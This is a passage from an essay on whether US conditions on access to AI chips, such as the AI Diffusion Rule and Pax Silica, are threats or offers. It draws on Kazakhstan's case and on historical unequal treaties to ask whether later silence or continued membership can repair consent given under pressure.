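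If those leaders did change their minds, other states would have reason to check their judgement. A government that fears a rival's progress will easily persuade itself that the progress is dangerous. Vagle (2026) argues in *Fear of China's AI Is the New Missile Gap* that Americans who expect China to win if the United States slows down misread Beijing's capabilities. The title refers to the false Cold War belief that the Soviet Union was far ahead in missiles. If Vagle is right, the United States could slow down somewhat without first forcing China into a deal, and the threat would be less necessary than it seems.

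An agency like Belfield's would be a better judge than the Council, provided the chip-exporting states did not control it. At a minimum, the states under pressure should see the evidence and be able to contest it. They cannot expect proof, because the draft is right that nobody can reliably predict when a system will become dangerous. But the pressure should be milder and more temporary when the evidence is weaker.

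### How China would read an extracted deal

Many Chinese readers would compare a slowdown won by trade threats with the treaties that foreign powers imposed on the Qing, and some are already suspicious of the idea of a slowdown. In Qi (2026), *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict*, a Global Times article, the telecoms analyst Ma Jihua says that American companies "all want others to slow down while they keep running". The article notes that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown while urging tighter controls on chip exports to China. The Global Times has an interest in this reading, but the two proposals together make it easy to believe.

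Similar suspicions extend to talks that involve no threat. *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV warned that safety talks could become another attempt to contain China's technological rise. *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China* (QOSHE, 2026) recounts a conversation with a counterpart in Beijing who, when told how long the United States and the Soviet Union had taken to coordinate on nuclear weapons, replied, "That did not end well for the Soviet Union."

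Thorbecke concludes that the two governments should keep AI safety separate from their economic contest, the opposite of what Goldstein and Salib recommend. AI Frontiers' *America First Meets Safety First* proposes that Washington reassure Beijing that it does not intend to use AI to destabilise the Communist Party's rule, so that Chinese leaders have room to be cautious. In *The Narrow Path to a Trump-Xi AI Deal*, Campbell (2026) thinks a sweeping slowdown is unlikely but sees an opening for cooperation on the most dangerous risks. That cooperation might not require a threat.

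Goldstein and Salib can answer the charge of containment, because the slowdown they want would also bind the United States. Whether Beijing believed them would depend on the terms. If Washington kept its chip controls during the slowdown, China would have to slow down while it was behind and unable to buy the chips it needs to catch up. That would leave it in the permanent second place that Goldstein and Salib say it will refuse.

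A Chinese government that accepted such a deal under threat would have little reason to honour it once the threat weakened. Scher and colleagues expect each power to distrust the other, and their draft agreement relies on inspections instead of goodwill. But inspecting a suspected site in China would require China's own vote, so a resentful China could refuse, and American intelligence agencies would have to learn what they could without an inspection.

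## Is access to chips on conditions a threat or an offer?

Suppose a government can buy advanced chips only if it accepts a condition set by the United States. On the narrow reading of Article 52, whether this is a threat or an offer makes no legal difference, because refusing to sell chips is not armed force. The distinction matters a great deal on the other views. A supporter of the wide reading has to show that the United States threatened something grave or unlawful, and applying Wertheimer's test requires knowing what the buyer ought to have had without the proposal. Critics of unequal treaties will count relief from a restriction as a benefit only if the stronger state was entitled to impose it. Anyone who wants to pressure holdouts for the sake of safety needs to know how much pressure they must justify.

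### The AI Diffusion Rule

In January 2025, a week before it left office, the Biden administration issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. It divided the world into three tiers. Buyers in 18 allied countries could have as many advanced chips as they wanted, while 23 countries under American arms embargoes, including China and Russia, could have almost none. For 2025 to 2027, every other country got a quota of 790 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of combined computing power. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework*, an analysis from early 2025, converts this into 49,901 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which would have cost roughly $1.25 billion.

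A government could double its chip quota by agreeing to align its "export control, clean energy, and technology security efforts" with those of the United States, according to the White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The doubled quota was 1.58 billion units, or about 100,000 chips, according to the law firm Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*.

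Countries could import some chips outside the quota. Orders of up to about 1,700 chips needed no licence and did not count towards it. Companies that passed a security review received their own allocations, up to 320,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2027 for a company based in a middle-tier country. But CSIS notes that American officials "strongly encouraged" such companies to get an assurance from their government first, and would examine their efforts to cut Chinese suppliers out of their supply chains. CSIS writes that countries had to "declare for Washington and eject Beijing" or risk falling behind.

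The main restrictions never applied. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) gave exporters until 15 May 2025 to comply, but on 13 May the Trump administration announced that it was withdrawing the rule and told officials not to enforce it. But the new licence exceptions were available from January, as the Bureau's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) explains, and Kazakhstan seems to have taken advantage of this.

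### Measuring from the cap and from the open market

The table shows what three imaginary countries would gain or lose if each could buy chips freely before the rule. The figures are in rounded H100-equivalents and ignore small orders and company allocations.

| Chips it wants, 2025–2027 | Can buy if it refuses to align | Can buy if it aligns | Gain from aligning, measured from the cap | Loss from refusing, measured from the open market | Loss even if it aligns |
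|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30,000 | 30,000 | 30,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 70,000 | 50,000 | 70,000 | 20,000 | 20,000 | 0 |
| 150,000 | 50,000 | 100,000 | 50,000 | 100,000 | 50,000 |

The American proposal to the third country is an offer of 50,000 extra chips if the baseline is the cap. Compared with the market the country had before, though, it is a threat to take away 100,000 chips, or 50,000 if the country cooperates. The first country has no reason to care, and the second would only regain what it could already buy by aligning its controls.

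American officials have used both baselines, and each administration chose the one that made its own policy look better. The Biden White House wrote that governments which signed could "double their chip caps", which treats the cap as the starting point. Four months later, the Bureau of Industry and Security objected in *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) that the policy would have hurt relations with dozens of countries "by downgrading them to second-tier status", which treats their previous, higher status as the starting point.

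Malaysia resembled the third country. CSIS expected Malaysia's data-centre capacity to grow from 100 megawatts in 2023 to about 3,500 by 2027, with nearly half designed for Nvidia's most powerful chips. An H100 and its supporting equipment use roughly 1.4 kilowatts, so that share could power more than a million H100s. Many would have come through American cloud companies with their own allocations, so Malaysia would not have lost the whole difference between that number and its quota of 50,000, but Malaysians would still have seen the quota as a loss.

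For some other countries the rule was an improvement, because it gave them a quota and let them place small orders without a licence. Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025) lists Kazakhstan in the country groups with tighter controls. CSIS points out that buyers in parts of Central Asia and the Middle East had previously needed a licence for any purchase of controlled chips.

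Even for Kazakhstan, though, the answer depends on which past date is used as the baseline, and there is no neutral way to choose one. The United States had imposed that licence requirement only in October 2023, so the rule was generous compared with 2024 but restrictive compared with early 2023.

Using what a buyer could have predicted does not help much either, because American policy has changed too often to predict. A prediction made in December 2024 would have been wrong by February 2025 and wrong again by June. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) calls recent policy "inconsistent and mercurial", with the administration relaxing controls on some chips while Congress tried to tighten them.

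The doubled quota would also have lost value over time. It was fixed until the end of 2027, while the amount of computing needed to keep up was growing quickly, so it would have met a smaller share of that need each year. A government that accepted the trade would have made a lasting change to its export laws in return for a benefit that declined. CSIS calculates that 50,000 H100s were equivalent to about 22,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips or 13,000 GB300s, and describes the cap as shrinking. That is slightly misleading, because the quota limited computing power, which is the same in each case.

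### What a state is owed

The remaining possibility is to set the baseline by what a state has a right to, as Wertheimer does. If no state has any claim to American chips, the United States is always making an offer, however poor the terms, but if states are entitled to buy chips on the open market, every quota is a threat. Most plausible answers lie between these two.

WTO rules give buyers some claim to access. Article XI of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) generally forbids members to limit exports to one another through quotas or licences. A country-by-country quota on chips clearly falls under this ban, so the United States would have had to rely on the national security exception. Members like Malaysia are therefore owed open access unless the security reason is good enough, and Washington maintains that each state judges this for itself.

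Völkerrechtsblog tries to base a broader entitlement to chips on the sovereign equality of states and the right to development, which the UN General Assembly declared in 1986. Neither readily supports a claim to a particular number of chips. Equal sovereignty gives states the same legal standing but does not entitle them to the same computing power, and the 1986 declaration does not specify which goods one country must sell another. The blog's stronger complaint is that a middle-tier state had no right to an explanation of its tier and nowhere to appeal. The rule was open for public comment, but foreign governments could not use this to contest their classification.

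A modest version of that complaint seems right. States may have no right to chips, but a government that controls nearly the whole supply of something other countries need arguably owes them criteria that are published, applied consistently and connected to a legitimate purpose. Under that standard, a condition should be judged by how closely it relates to the reason for restricting the chips.

The rule's demand for stronger export controls passes the test because American officials feared that buyers would resell chips to China, and a government that cannot prevent resale is a riskier customer. The demand on clean energy is harder to connect with that fear. CSIS identifies the rule's stated objective as keeping middle-tier countries at least a generation behind the frontier, which also goes well beyond preventing resale. The White House's fact sheet said the policy was meant to keep powerful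 systems from adversaries and to ensure that "the world's AI runs on American rails". Keeping systems from adversaries could justify some conditions that the aim of spreading American technology could not.

A demand to leave a rival organisation, like the one in the August 2026 draft letter, would need more justification if Washington ever tied it to chip licences. Membership in WAICO could affect security if it gave Chinese officials access to a member's data centres, but if it only meant attending meetings in Shanghai, the condition would be unrelated to the danger posed by the chips.

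The United States has also tried to influence the buyer's other options. On the day it withdrew the rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security announced guidance warning industry about the risks of using advanced Chinese chips, including certain models of Huawei's Ascend. This recalls Zimmerman's island, where the only employer also stops people from building boats. The comparison is limited, because a warning does not take Ascend chips away from anyone, but the warning does make the American offer look better than it otherwise would.

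After the withdrawal, the Trump administration presented its policy as export promotion. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes the Export of American AI Technologies* (2025) announced a programme to sell allies and partners "full-stack" packages of hardware, models and applications. The packages still had to comply with export controls, so a buyer could not tell how good the offer was without knowing which licences the US would grant.

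### Joining willingly and still losing

All these comparisons assume that a state which prefers joining to staying out has gained something. The political scientist Lloyd Gruber argued in *Ruling the World* (2000) that this can be false. A group of states may benefit from creating an institution without the others. Once it exists, the others can no longer keep the status quo and have to choose between joining and being left behind. They may join eagerly even though they would have preferred that the institution had never been built. Gruber called the founders' ability to remove the status quo in this way "go-it-alone power".

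Let *q* be the value to a state of the old situation, *o* the value of staying outside once the others have gone ahead, and *j* the value of joining. The state joins if *j* is greater than *o*. It is nevertheless worse off than before if *j* is less than *q*. Gruber's cases are those in which

*o* < *j* < *q*.

The country that wanted 150,000 chips fits this description if one counts only chips. It had 150,000 before, and would now get 100,000 if it aligned or 50,000 if it stayed out. Its minister could sign with real enthusiasm, and a spokesperson could truthfully say that nobody forced the minister to sign.

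Mexico is one of Gruber's examples. After Canada and the United States concluded a free trade agreement in 1988, Mexico risked losing exports and investment to Canada. In 1990 its president, Carlos Salinas, sought a similar deal, which became the North American Free Trade Agreement. On Gruber's account, Mexico would have preferred that neither agreement existed. That is hard to prove. Salinas and his economists were already opening the economy, and a treaty would make it harder for their successors to close it again, so *j* may have been higher than *q* for them. Whether a state lost therefore depends partly on whose preferences we treat as the state's.

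The founders in such a case need not threaten anyone. They go ahead because they benefit from doing so, whether or not the others follow. Carrying out a threat, by contrast, normally harms the party that made it, and the threat would be pointless if the other side's answer did not matter. This suggests a test for chip controls. Restricting sales to a country is a threat if Washington would do it only to make the country join, but a change in circumstances, however unwelcome, if Washington would do it regardless of what the country joined.

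### The World Trade Organization's single package

The founding of the WTO is probably the largest case of this kind. Under the old GATT, states could decline some of the rules. In the 1970s negotiators wrote separate codes on subjects such as subsidies and technical standards. Most developing countries did not sign them and still kept their basic trading rights.

In the next round of talks, which ran from 1986 to 1994, rich countries wanted rules on services, patents and copyright. Brazil and India led the opposition. The package signed at Marrakesh in April 1994 combined nearly all the new agreements, and a state had to accept or refuse it as a whole. A country that wanted secure access to export markets therefore had to accept the patent rules too.

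Refusing to join the WTO would not have preserved the old arrangement under the GATT. Richard Steinberg's "In the Shadow of Law or Power?" (2002) describes how the United States and the European Community joined the WTO and withdrew from the old GATT, which ended their duty to give their best tariff rates to GATT members that stayed out of the WTO. The WTO opened on 1 January 1995, and GATT members had agreed that the old treaty would end a year after that. Nearly all of the 128 GATT members had joined the WTO by the spring of 1997.

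Developing countries did get things they wanted. Rich countries agreed to phase out their quotas on textiles and clothing over ten years and to bring farm trade under common rules. A binding dispute system also offered some protection against unilateral American sanctions. Several governments were cutting their tariffs anyway. Many countries outside the GATT, including China, spent years negotiating to join the new organisation. These facts suggest that for many members, joining was better than the old situation, not merely better than being excluded.

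Others probably lost, at least at first. In a 2000 World Bank paper, Michael Finger and Philip Schuler estimated that carrying out just three of the agreements, on customs valuation, food and plant safety, and intellectual property, would cost a country about $150 million. For many of the poorest members, that was a whole year's development budget. These countries also received some market access, but a poor state that sold few textiles and imported most of its medicines had little to offset the cost.

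The evidence shows that the United States and the European Community made staying out of the WTO worse. Whether joining left a state worse off than before varied by country, and economists cannot observe what 1996 would have looked like under the old GATT.

The United States also used ordinary threats. In 1988 it put 100 per cent tariffs on some Brazilian goods because Brazil did not patent medicines, and it lifted them in 1990 after Brazil's government promised to change the law. On Wertheimer's account, these tariffs could have been coercive but the single package could not, even though far more countries lost out because of the package. The GATT had always let members leave at short notice, so leaving it violated nobody's rights, whereas the tariffs were hard to reconcile with what the United States had promised.

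Gruber's argument undermines the common inference that an agreement must have been good for a state because the state signed it freely, but it does not make the state's consent invalid. Ministers in 1994 could freely choose the better of two options after other governments had removed a third.

### What Kazakhstan joined and what it needs

Kazakhstan signed the Pax Silica Declaration in Washington on 25 June 2026 and WAICO's founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July. The next day, President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev sat beside Xi Jinping at the AI conference in Shanghai and opened his speech in Mandarin. *Why Kazakhstan Joined Both the American and Chinese AI Initiatives*, published on 22 October by the British defence institute RUSI, found that Kazakhstan was still the only Pax Silica signatory in WAICO.

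Both of Kazakhstan's national supercomputers run on Nvidia's H200 chips. The first was due in 2024. *Kazakhstan's Bid for AI Sovereignty* (The Diplomat, March 2025) reported that American export restrictions had delayed the chips and slowed the project, which the government was running with the Emirati company Presight. Kazakhstan could not turn to Russia, its traditional supplier of computing systems, because Russia was also short of AI chips.

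In The Astana Times' *Kazakhstan's New Supercomputer Marks Breakthrough in National Tech Independence*, the minister responsible, Zhaslan Madiyev, said that the Diffusion Rule, the American quota system of January 2025, had let Kazakhstan import the hardware without a special licence. Officials rushed to design the supercomputer, upgrade the data centre and take delivery because they expected stricter rules in May. Tokayev launched the machine that July.

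The supercomputer's size is consistent with Madiyev's account. It performs up to two exaflops, or two billion billion low-precision calculations a second. That takes roughly 500 to 1,000 H200s, depending on how one counts, well below the 1,700 that anyone outside the embargoed countries could order without a licence. The policy may be why Kazakhstan got its first large AI machine, even though Malaysia had good reason to see it as a threat.

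Its next project is much bigger. In June 2026 the AI ministry and the state telecoms company, Kazakhtelecom, signed framework agreements with Firebird, an American data-centre developer that works with Nvidia, for a site at Ekibastuz, a coal-mining and power-generating city. According to the office of Kazakhstan's prime minister, the project is a $10 billion investment in 100,000 chips, including Nvidia's GB300 and Vera Rubin, and should earn at least $3 billion a year from exports. Construction has begun, and Madiyev plans to open 186 megawatts of capacity in 2027.

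If all 100,000 chips were GB300s, they would be more than seven times the old national quota. The doubled quota would have covered only about a quarter of them, although an American developer might have used a company allocation instead. Kazakhstan has thus gone from planning an order too small to need a licence to planning one that Washington could stop at any point.

Kazakhstan also depends on American software. RUSI notes that the country's two main Kazakh-language models are built on weights released by Meta, and that Google has agreed to run part of its cloud from Astana. Kazakh engineers already have Meta's weights, so the dependence on chips is the most exposed of these dependencies.

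Chinese companies supply much of the rest. CAPS Unlock (2026) traces cooperation on Kazakhstan's digital infrastructure back to around 2000, with many memoranda between Kazakhtelecom and firms such as Huawei and China Telecom. GMF, a transatlantic policy institute, finds that Central Asian states depend on Russia and China at every level of their technology. During Tokayev's visit to Shanghai in July 2026, Kazakh and Chinese companies signed more than 70 agreements with a stated value of more than $15 billion. According to The Times of Central Asia's *Kazakhstan Prepares for China Investment Forum While Pursuing U.S. AI Ties* (2026), these included projects with Huawei and, more surprisingly, the Ekibastuz site. An American official would therefore have some reason to worry about Chinese access to Nvidia chips there.

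### The case that Kazakhstan chose freely

Tokayev told the Shanghai conference that "no country should remain only a consumer of artificial intelligence". About half of Kazakhstan's export income comes from oil, and its government hopes AI can become an export industry and improve public services. It needs suppliers to do this and wants a say in the rules. These are ordinary reasons for joining international bodies, and they would explain both signatures even if no one had pressured Kazakhstan.

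They also fit what the country has done for decades. Belfer Center (2026) calls Kazakhstan "a hedger" that has built ties with Russia, China, the United States and Europe since the early years of its independence. Kemelova (2026), in *Experts*, describes the aim as working with competing powers without depending on any one of them. Kazakhstan was following its own policy when it joined both AI arrangements within three weeks.

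Kazakhstan also has bargaining power. It mined about 40 per cent of the world's uranium in 2025 and supplied 28 per cent of what American reactor operators received, according to The Times of Central Asia's *Kazakhstan's Role in Pax Silica After WAICO* (2026). This leverage works slowly because reactor operators keep stocks of fuel, whereas a data centre earns nothing while it waits for a licence. Still, Washington wants Kazakh minerals, so it has a reason not to bully Kazakhstan.

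Kazakhstan's conduct since August supports the same conclusion, because it has at least not behaved as if the warning left it helpless. Kazakh officials did not comment publicly on the draft letter, and Eurasianet's *US effort to pressure Central Asian states on AI development falling flat* (2026) reported that they kept working with China. On 18 August, four days after the news broke, the two countries' academies of sciences agreed to build an AI platform for research. In an interview with Xinhua, published by early September, Tokayev said AI must not become an "instrument of geopolitical confrontation and pressure" and that his approach to the issue was aligned with Beijing's. The Times of Central Asia found no established connection between this remark and the letter, and no public evidence that Washington had ever asked Kazakhstan to choose. By late October, Kazakhstan was still in both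 arrangements.

### The case that it did not

Kazakhstan may have joined both sides because it was confidently hedging, or because it feared offending either side. It borders China and trades heavily with it, and the other four Central Asian states also signed WAICO's agreement. The Belfer Center adds that Kazakhstan leans towards China partly to protect itself from Russia. Neither these facts nor the list of signatures can prove whether Tokayev was afraid to stay away from Shanghai.

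Kazakh officials had already learned from the delay to their supercomputer how much an American licence mattered. Eighteen months later the government was planning a site that needed perhaps a hundred times as many chips, and it signed the Pax Silica Declaration in the same month as the framework agreements with Firebird. An American negotiator would not have needed to mention licences. Dougherty would treat consent as invalid if it was given because the other party had a reputation for punishing refusal, provided the victim could legitimately complain about the punishment.

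The sceptic's case is weakest on that proviso. As far as anyone has shown, the United States delayed the first chips under a general licensing rule and did not aim the delay at Kazakhstan's diplomacy. Pax Silica did not yet exist. The accession was coerced only if Kazakhstan expected worse licensing decisions specifically for staying out, and was owed better ones.

Gruber's account fits Kazakhstan better than coercion does. Before October 2023, Kazakh buyers needed no special permission for Nvidia's best chips. By 2026 they did, and the American coalition, Pax Silica, was promising access to "trusted partners". If Kazakhstan would have preferred the earlier market to membership, it joined willingly and still ended up with less than it had before. But that loss came from the licensing rules, not from Pax Silica, and any assessment of it should account for how little AI industry Kazakhstan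 had in 2023.

For now, it seems more plausible that Kazakhstan chose freely among options that other governments had narrowed. Zamir Karazhanov, a Kazakh political scientist, made a similar point in The Times of Central Asia's *Kazakhstan Navigates Rival U.S. and China AI Frameworks* (2026). He thinks an attempt to pressure the country would fail. He also thinks it still relies on foreign partners for much of its advanced hardware, which is compatible with his first view only as long as nobody withholds that hardware.

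### Evidence that would settle such cases

Records of the negotiations would help most. If American officials discussed chip licences while inviting Kazakhstan into Pax Silica, a cable or a minister's notes would probably show it and who raised the subject first. It would matter whether the officials said "members will find licensing easier" or "your pending application depends on this". The wording of anything Chinese officials said about loans or trade before the signing in Shanghai would matter too. Governments rarely publish such papers within a decade, although they sometimes come out sooner after a dispute or a change of government.

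Licence decisions would be easier to count. One could compare how often, and how quickly, the United States approved exports to Kazakhstan before and after June 2026. A simple before-and-after comparison would mislead, because American policy towards everyone keeps changing. Uzbekistan offers a rough control. It joined WAICO, had not joined Pax Silica by late August, and wants American chips; an aide to its president told a forum in Tashkent that month that it hoped to have access to both countries' technology. If *K* is the approval rate for Kazakhstan and *U* the rate for Uzbekistan, the figure of interest is

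(*K* after − *K* before) − (*U* after − *U* before).

A positive number would mean that approvals for the new member improved relative to its neighbour's, but this could reflect either a reward for joining or a punishment for staying out. Membership would look like an offer if Kazakhstan's approvals rose while Uzbekistan's stayed the same, and much more like a threat if Uzbekistan's fell while Kazakhstan's stayed the same. Either pattern could still have an innocent cause, such as better security at Ekibastuz or a smuggling case in Tashkent. The two countries also buy few large shipments, so a handful of decisions could swing the result, and American law generally keeps individual applications confidential.

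How Washington treats states that refuse to join would help show whether conditional access to chips is a threat or an offer. Around ten governments signed the June statement on AI but stayed out of Pax Silica. If they keep getting chips on the same terms as similar members, it will be hard to argue that members joined under threat. If several lose licences soon after declining an invitation, with no security reason given, later accessions will look more coerced, even if nobody directly threatens the states that join. The same information would be useful for countries that turned down WAICO, including whether Chinese lenders or mineral exporters treated them differently afterwards.

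Finally, the quality of the alternatives matters, since on Wertheimer's account a threat coerces only someone who has no reasonable choice. In early 2025, CSIS put Huawei's chips one or two generations behind Nvidia's. It gave the Ascend 910B's speed as 280 to 400 trillion operations a second, compared with 2,250 trillion for Nvidia's best chip, and expected China to keep most of its limited output. An interviewee in The Diplomat thought Huawei's newer chips were "not as good yet" but "good enough" for Kazakhstan.

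Both could be right, because a ministry that wants to run a Kazakh-language chatbot needs far less computing power than a company that wants to sell it to the world. Chatham House also points out that better algorithms and smaller models let developers do more with weaker hardware. By late 2026 the comparison needs redoing with current chips, and it should also cover price, software and delivery dates. A written quote from Huawei for a site the size of Ekibastuz would be better evidence of how free Kazakhstan is to refuse than any benchmark.

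## Can silence, continued membership or later ratification repair pressured consent?

Suppose a state joined an AI arrangement under pressure severe and wrongful enough to invalidate its consent. Ten years later it is still a member. It attends the meetings, pays its dues, buys chips on members' terms and has never complained. The other members will say that it has agreed by now, whatever happened at the start. A critic will answer that the state stays silent because it is still under the pressure that made it sign.

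### Locke's highway and Hume's ship

Locke needed to explain how people could consent without saying so, because few have ever expressly agreed to obey their government. He argued in the *Second Treatise* that people tacitly consent to a government's laws by enjoying any part of its territory, whether they own land, lodge for a week or travel freely on the highway. By analogy, a state that takes an arrangement's benefits would tacitly consent to its rules.

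Locke put limits on this idea that its later users often leave out. Tacit consent binds a person only while the enjoyment lasts, so a landowner who sells his land may leave and join another commonwealth. Locke also did not think that time turns submission into consent. He wrote that the Greek Christians could justly throw off Turkish rule whenever they got the chance, although the Ottomans had conquered their ancestors more than two centuries earlier and the Greeks had presumably used Ottoman highways.

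In "Of the Original Contract" (1748), David Hume attacked the idea that people consent to a government by staying in its territory. He argued that staying can express consent only if a person believes that the matter depends on his choice. In his view, a poor peasant who speaks no foreign language and lives on each day's wages has no real choice about leaving his country. Hume compared the peasant to a man who was carried aboard a ship while asleep and can leave only by jumping into the sea. Remaining aboard does not show that the man consents to the captain's authority.

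Hume still thought the peasant should obey the law, because society cannot survive without government. He also observed that people gradually come to accept a conqueror's dynasty without supposing that they ever promised it anything. Someone could similarly argue that the members of an AI arrangement should comply with it because it is useful and settled. But that argument does not depend on consent, since it would apply equally to a state that had protested every year.

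### When silence counts

Silence does sometimes express consent. In "Tacit Consent and Political Obligation" (1976), the American philosopher A. John Simmons imagined a chairman who moves the next board meeting to Tuesday, asks for objections and hears none. The board members have agreed to the change. Simmons gave five conditions for this:

1. It is clear that the situation calls for consent or dissent, and the silent person knows this.
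2. There is a definite and reasonable period for objecting, and the person knows how to object.
3. The person knows when that period ends.
4. The accepted way of objecting is reasonable and fairly easy.
5. Objecting does not have extremely harmful consequences for the person.

Without the first three conditions, an observer cannot tell whether silence means consent or inattention. The other two exclude cases such as a chairman inviting objections but asking objectors to signal by cutting off an arm.

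Simmons also denied that accepting a benefit amounts to consent. People can owe something for a benefit, perhaps out of fairness, without having agreed to anything. A state that bought its chips has already paid for them, and using them doesn't imply that it also agreed to the seller's foreign policy.

Suppose a state signed a declaration to secure chip licences, and its hospitals, tax office and universities run on American hardware. If the declaration has no renewal date, nobody has asked the government since it signed whether it still agrees, and there has been no period in which its silence would have counted as agreement. The first three conditions therefore fail for a procedural reason that the founders could easily fix. The fourth is met, since any foreign ministry can write a letter of withdrawal.

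The fifth is harder to judge. A state that lost its supplier would normally keep the chips it had. Data-centre companies tend to plan on AI servers lasting five or six years, so the state would fall behind gradually as machines wore out and software support lapsed. A rich state could use that time to rebuild around other hardware, but a poor one that had trained its engineers on a single company's software might not manage it. The danger would be far greater if the exporter could switch off running systems, or if the state owned no chips and rented its computing power from foreign cloud companies.

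Leaving any arrangement worth joining means losing something, but Simmons's fifth condition need not rule out consent in every successful organisation, because not every loss counts against consent. A member that leaves should expect to lose the organisation's benefits, but not access to goods that comparable non-members can still buy. If a former member ends up roughly where a similar state that never joined stands, with enough notice to change suppliers, its earlier decision to stay is decent evidence that it wanted to. If it ends up much worse off than that, its years of membership are poor evidence that it wanted to stay, because the penalty for leaving could also explain them.

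### What the law allows silence to repair

The Vienna Convention lets later conduct repair some defects in consent. Under Article 45, a state loses the right to challenge a treaty on certain grounds if, once it knows the facts, it expressly agrees that the treaty is valid or acquiesces through its conduct. The rule covers error, fraud, corruption of a negotiator and breaches of domestic rules on who may sign, as well as ending a treaty because of the other side's breach or a fundamental change of circumstances. It does not cover coercion, which falls under Articles 51 and 52.

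A state can lose a claim to territory by staying silent, as Thailand did in the dispute over the temple of Preah Vihear. A treaty of 1904 put the border between Siam (now Thailand) and French-ruled Cambodia along a watershed, which would have left the temple in Siam. French officers drew a map that put it in Cambodia. Siamese officials received the map in 1908, asked for more copies and did not object. Thailand later argued that the map was mistaken, but the International Court of Justice held in 1962 that the circumstances had called for a reaction within a reasonable period, and that Thailand had accepted the line by not reacting.

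Prince Damrong, who had been Siam's interior minister when the map arrived, visited the temple in 1930. A French official in uniform received him with the French flag flying, and Siam made no protest. The prince's daughter later explained that everyone knew a protest would only give the French an excuse to seize more land. Wellington Koo, a Chinese judge who had spent much of his diplomatic career trying to end the unequal treaties, cited her explanation in his dissent. Thailand pleaded error, not coercion, so the majority could treat the silence as acceptance. Her account still illustrates why the drafters kept coercion out of Article 45.

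The International Law Commission gave a similar reason in its commentary. It wanted a coerced state to be able to decide freely on its future relations with its coercer, and feared that a rule on acquiescence would weaken that protection. A state that discovers a fraud usually has no reason to hide it, whereas a coerced state knows the facts from the start and can be kept silent by the same threat that made it sign. If silence repaired the treaty, a coercer would only have to maintain the threat for long enough.

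This reasoning is weaker once the threat has ended. A state that has been safe for thirty years could in principle still declare an old treaty void because its terms had become inconvenient. If the state wants to keep the arrangement, it can use the Commission's remedy and conclude a new treaty, which binds from its own date unless the parties agree to apply it to earlier events.

Lawyers should be strict about what counts as a new treaty. International law recognises unwritten agreements, so a coercer could claim that thirty years of performance amounted to one. Accepting that claim would let acquiescence count as a new agreement. A separate text, negotiated after the threat has ended, avoids most of this problem.

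For AI arrangements, the effect of Article 45 depends on which rule a state relies on. On the narrow reading of Article 52, economic pressure leaves consent valid, so there is nothing to repair. If grave economic pressure counts as force, silence never repairs the consent. A state that instead complains of unlawful intervention can lose its claim by waiting, because under the Commission's 2001 articles on state responsibility an injured state may waive a claim or acquiesce in its lapse. If victims of unlawful economic threats ever gained the right to choose whether to end a treaty, that right should have a time limit that starts when the threat stops, so that the other members eventually know whether the state is staying.

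### How Japan and China replaced their treaties

Japan lived under consular courts and fixed tariffs for about forty years. Its 1858 treaty with the United States let either side ask for revision from July 1872, but gave neither a right to leave if the other refused. Japan asked many times. In 1878 the United States agreed to return control of the tariff if the other treaty powers did the same, but Britain refused. In the 1880s Japanese ministers offered to seat foreign judges in Japanese courts. This compromise was so unpopular that in 1889 a nationalist threw a bomb at the foreign minister, Ōkuma Shigenobu, who lost a leg.

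Britain finally signed a new treaty on 16 July 1894. It ended the consular courts in 1899, and in return Japan opened its interior to British residents and trade. The other powers followed, and new treaties in 1911 gave Japan full control of its tariff. By then Japan had modern legal codes and had defeated China and Russia in war.

Japan had obeyed the old treaties throughout, so its conduct alone would have suggested that it accepted them, but its diplomatic notes showed that it did not. The new treaties replaced the old terms without declaring the old treaties void. This gave Japan most of what it wanted and spared Britain from admitting a wrong.

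China took longer to regain control of its tariffs and courts. The United States recognised its tariff autonomy in July 1928, most other powers did so within months, and Japan did so in May 1930. The Nationalist government announced that foreign courts would end on 1 January 1930, but Britain and the United States did not accept a unilateral deadline, and talks stalled after Japan invaded Manchuria in 1931. The two powers gave up their courts in treaties signed on 11 January 1943, when Japan occupied most of the cities where those courts had sat.

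Even then the bargaining was uneven. China also wanted Britain to return the New Territories, the leased land that makes up most of Hong Kong. Britain refused, and Chiang Kai-shek signed without it because he needed his allies. His foreign minister sent the British a note reserving China's right to raise the matter later. A government in no position to refuse can at least send such a note, which makes it hard to read its silence on the point as agreement.

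In both cases, renegotiation succeeded because the weaker state had become stronger or more useful. No legal rule produced that change, and small states cannot count on it. Tariff terms on AI hardware might be open to revision within a few years, but a state with no uranium, factories or strategic ports could wait much longer than Japan did.

### The border China kept

China's settlement with Russia is a better test of whether a free agreement can replace a forced one, because the terms hardly changed. Under the treaties of Aigun (1858) and Peking (1860), Russia gained roughly a million square kilometres north of the Amur river and east of the Ussuri, including the site of Vladivostok. In the 1960s Beijing called these treaties unequal but offered to base a settlement on them if Moscow admitted that they were unequal. Moscow refused, and in 1969 Chinese and Soviet soldiers fought over Zhenbao,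 a small island in the Ussuri.

In May 1991 the two governments agreed on most of the eastern border, using the existing border treaties as the basis and generally following the main channel of the navigable rivers. A 1994 agreement covered a short western stretch. In 2004 they divided the last disputed islands, including a large one opposite Khabarovsk, about equally. China got Zhenbao and many other river islands, but not Vladivostok.

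On the Chinese view that unequal treaties do not bind, the border now rests on the agreements made since 1991. Both sides probably made those agreements freely. Both had nuclear weapons, neither was threatening to invade the other, and the Soviet Union was months from collapse when it signed the first one. China could have left the border unsettled, as it has with India. The political scientist Taylor Fravel has argued that Chinese leaders tended to compromise on borders when they felt insecure at home, and in 1991 Beijing was still dealing with the aftermath of Tiananmen. But settling a foreign dispute because of domestic worries is an ordinary political choice.

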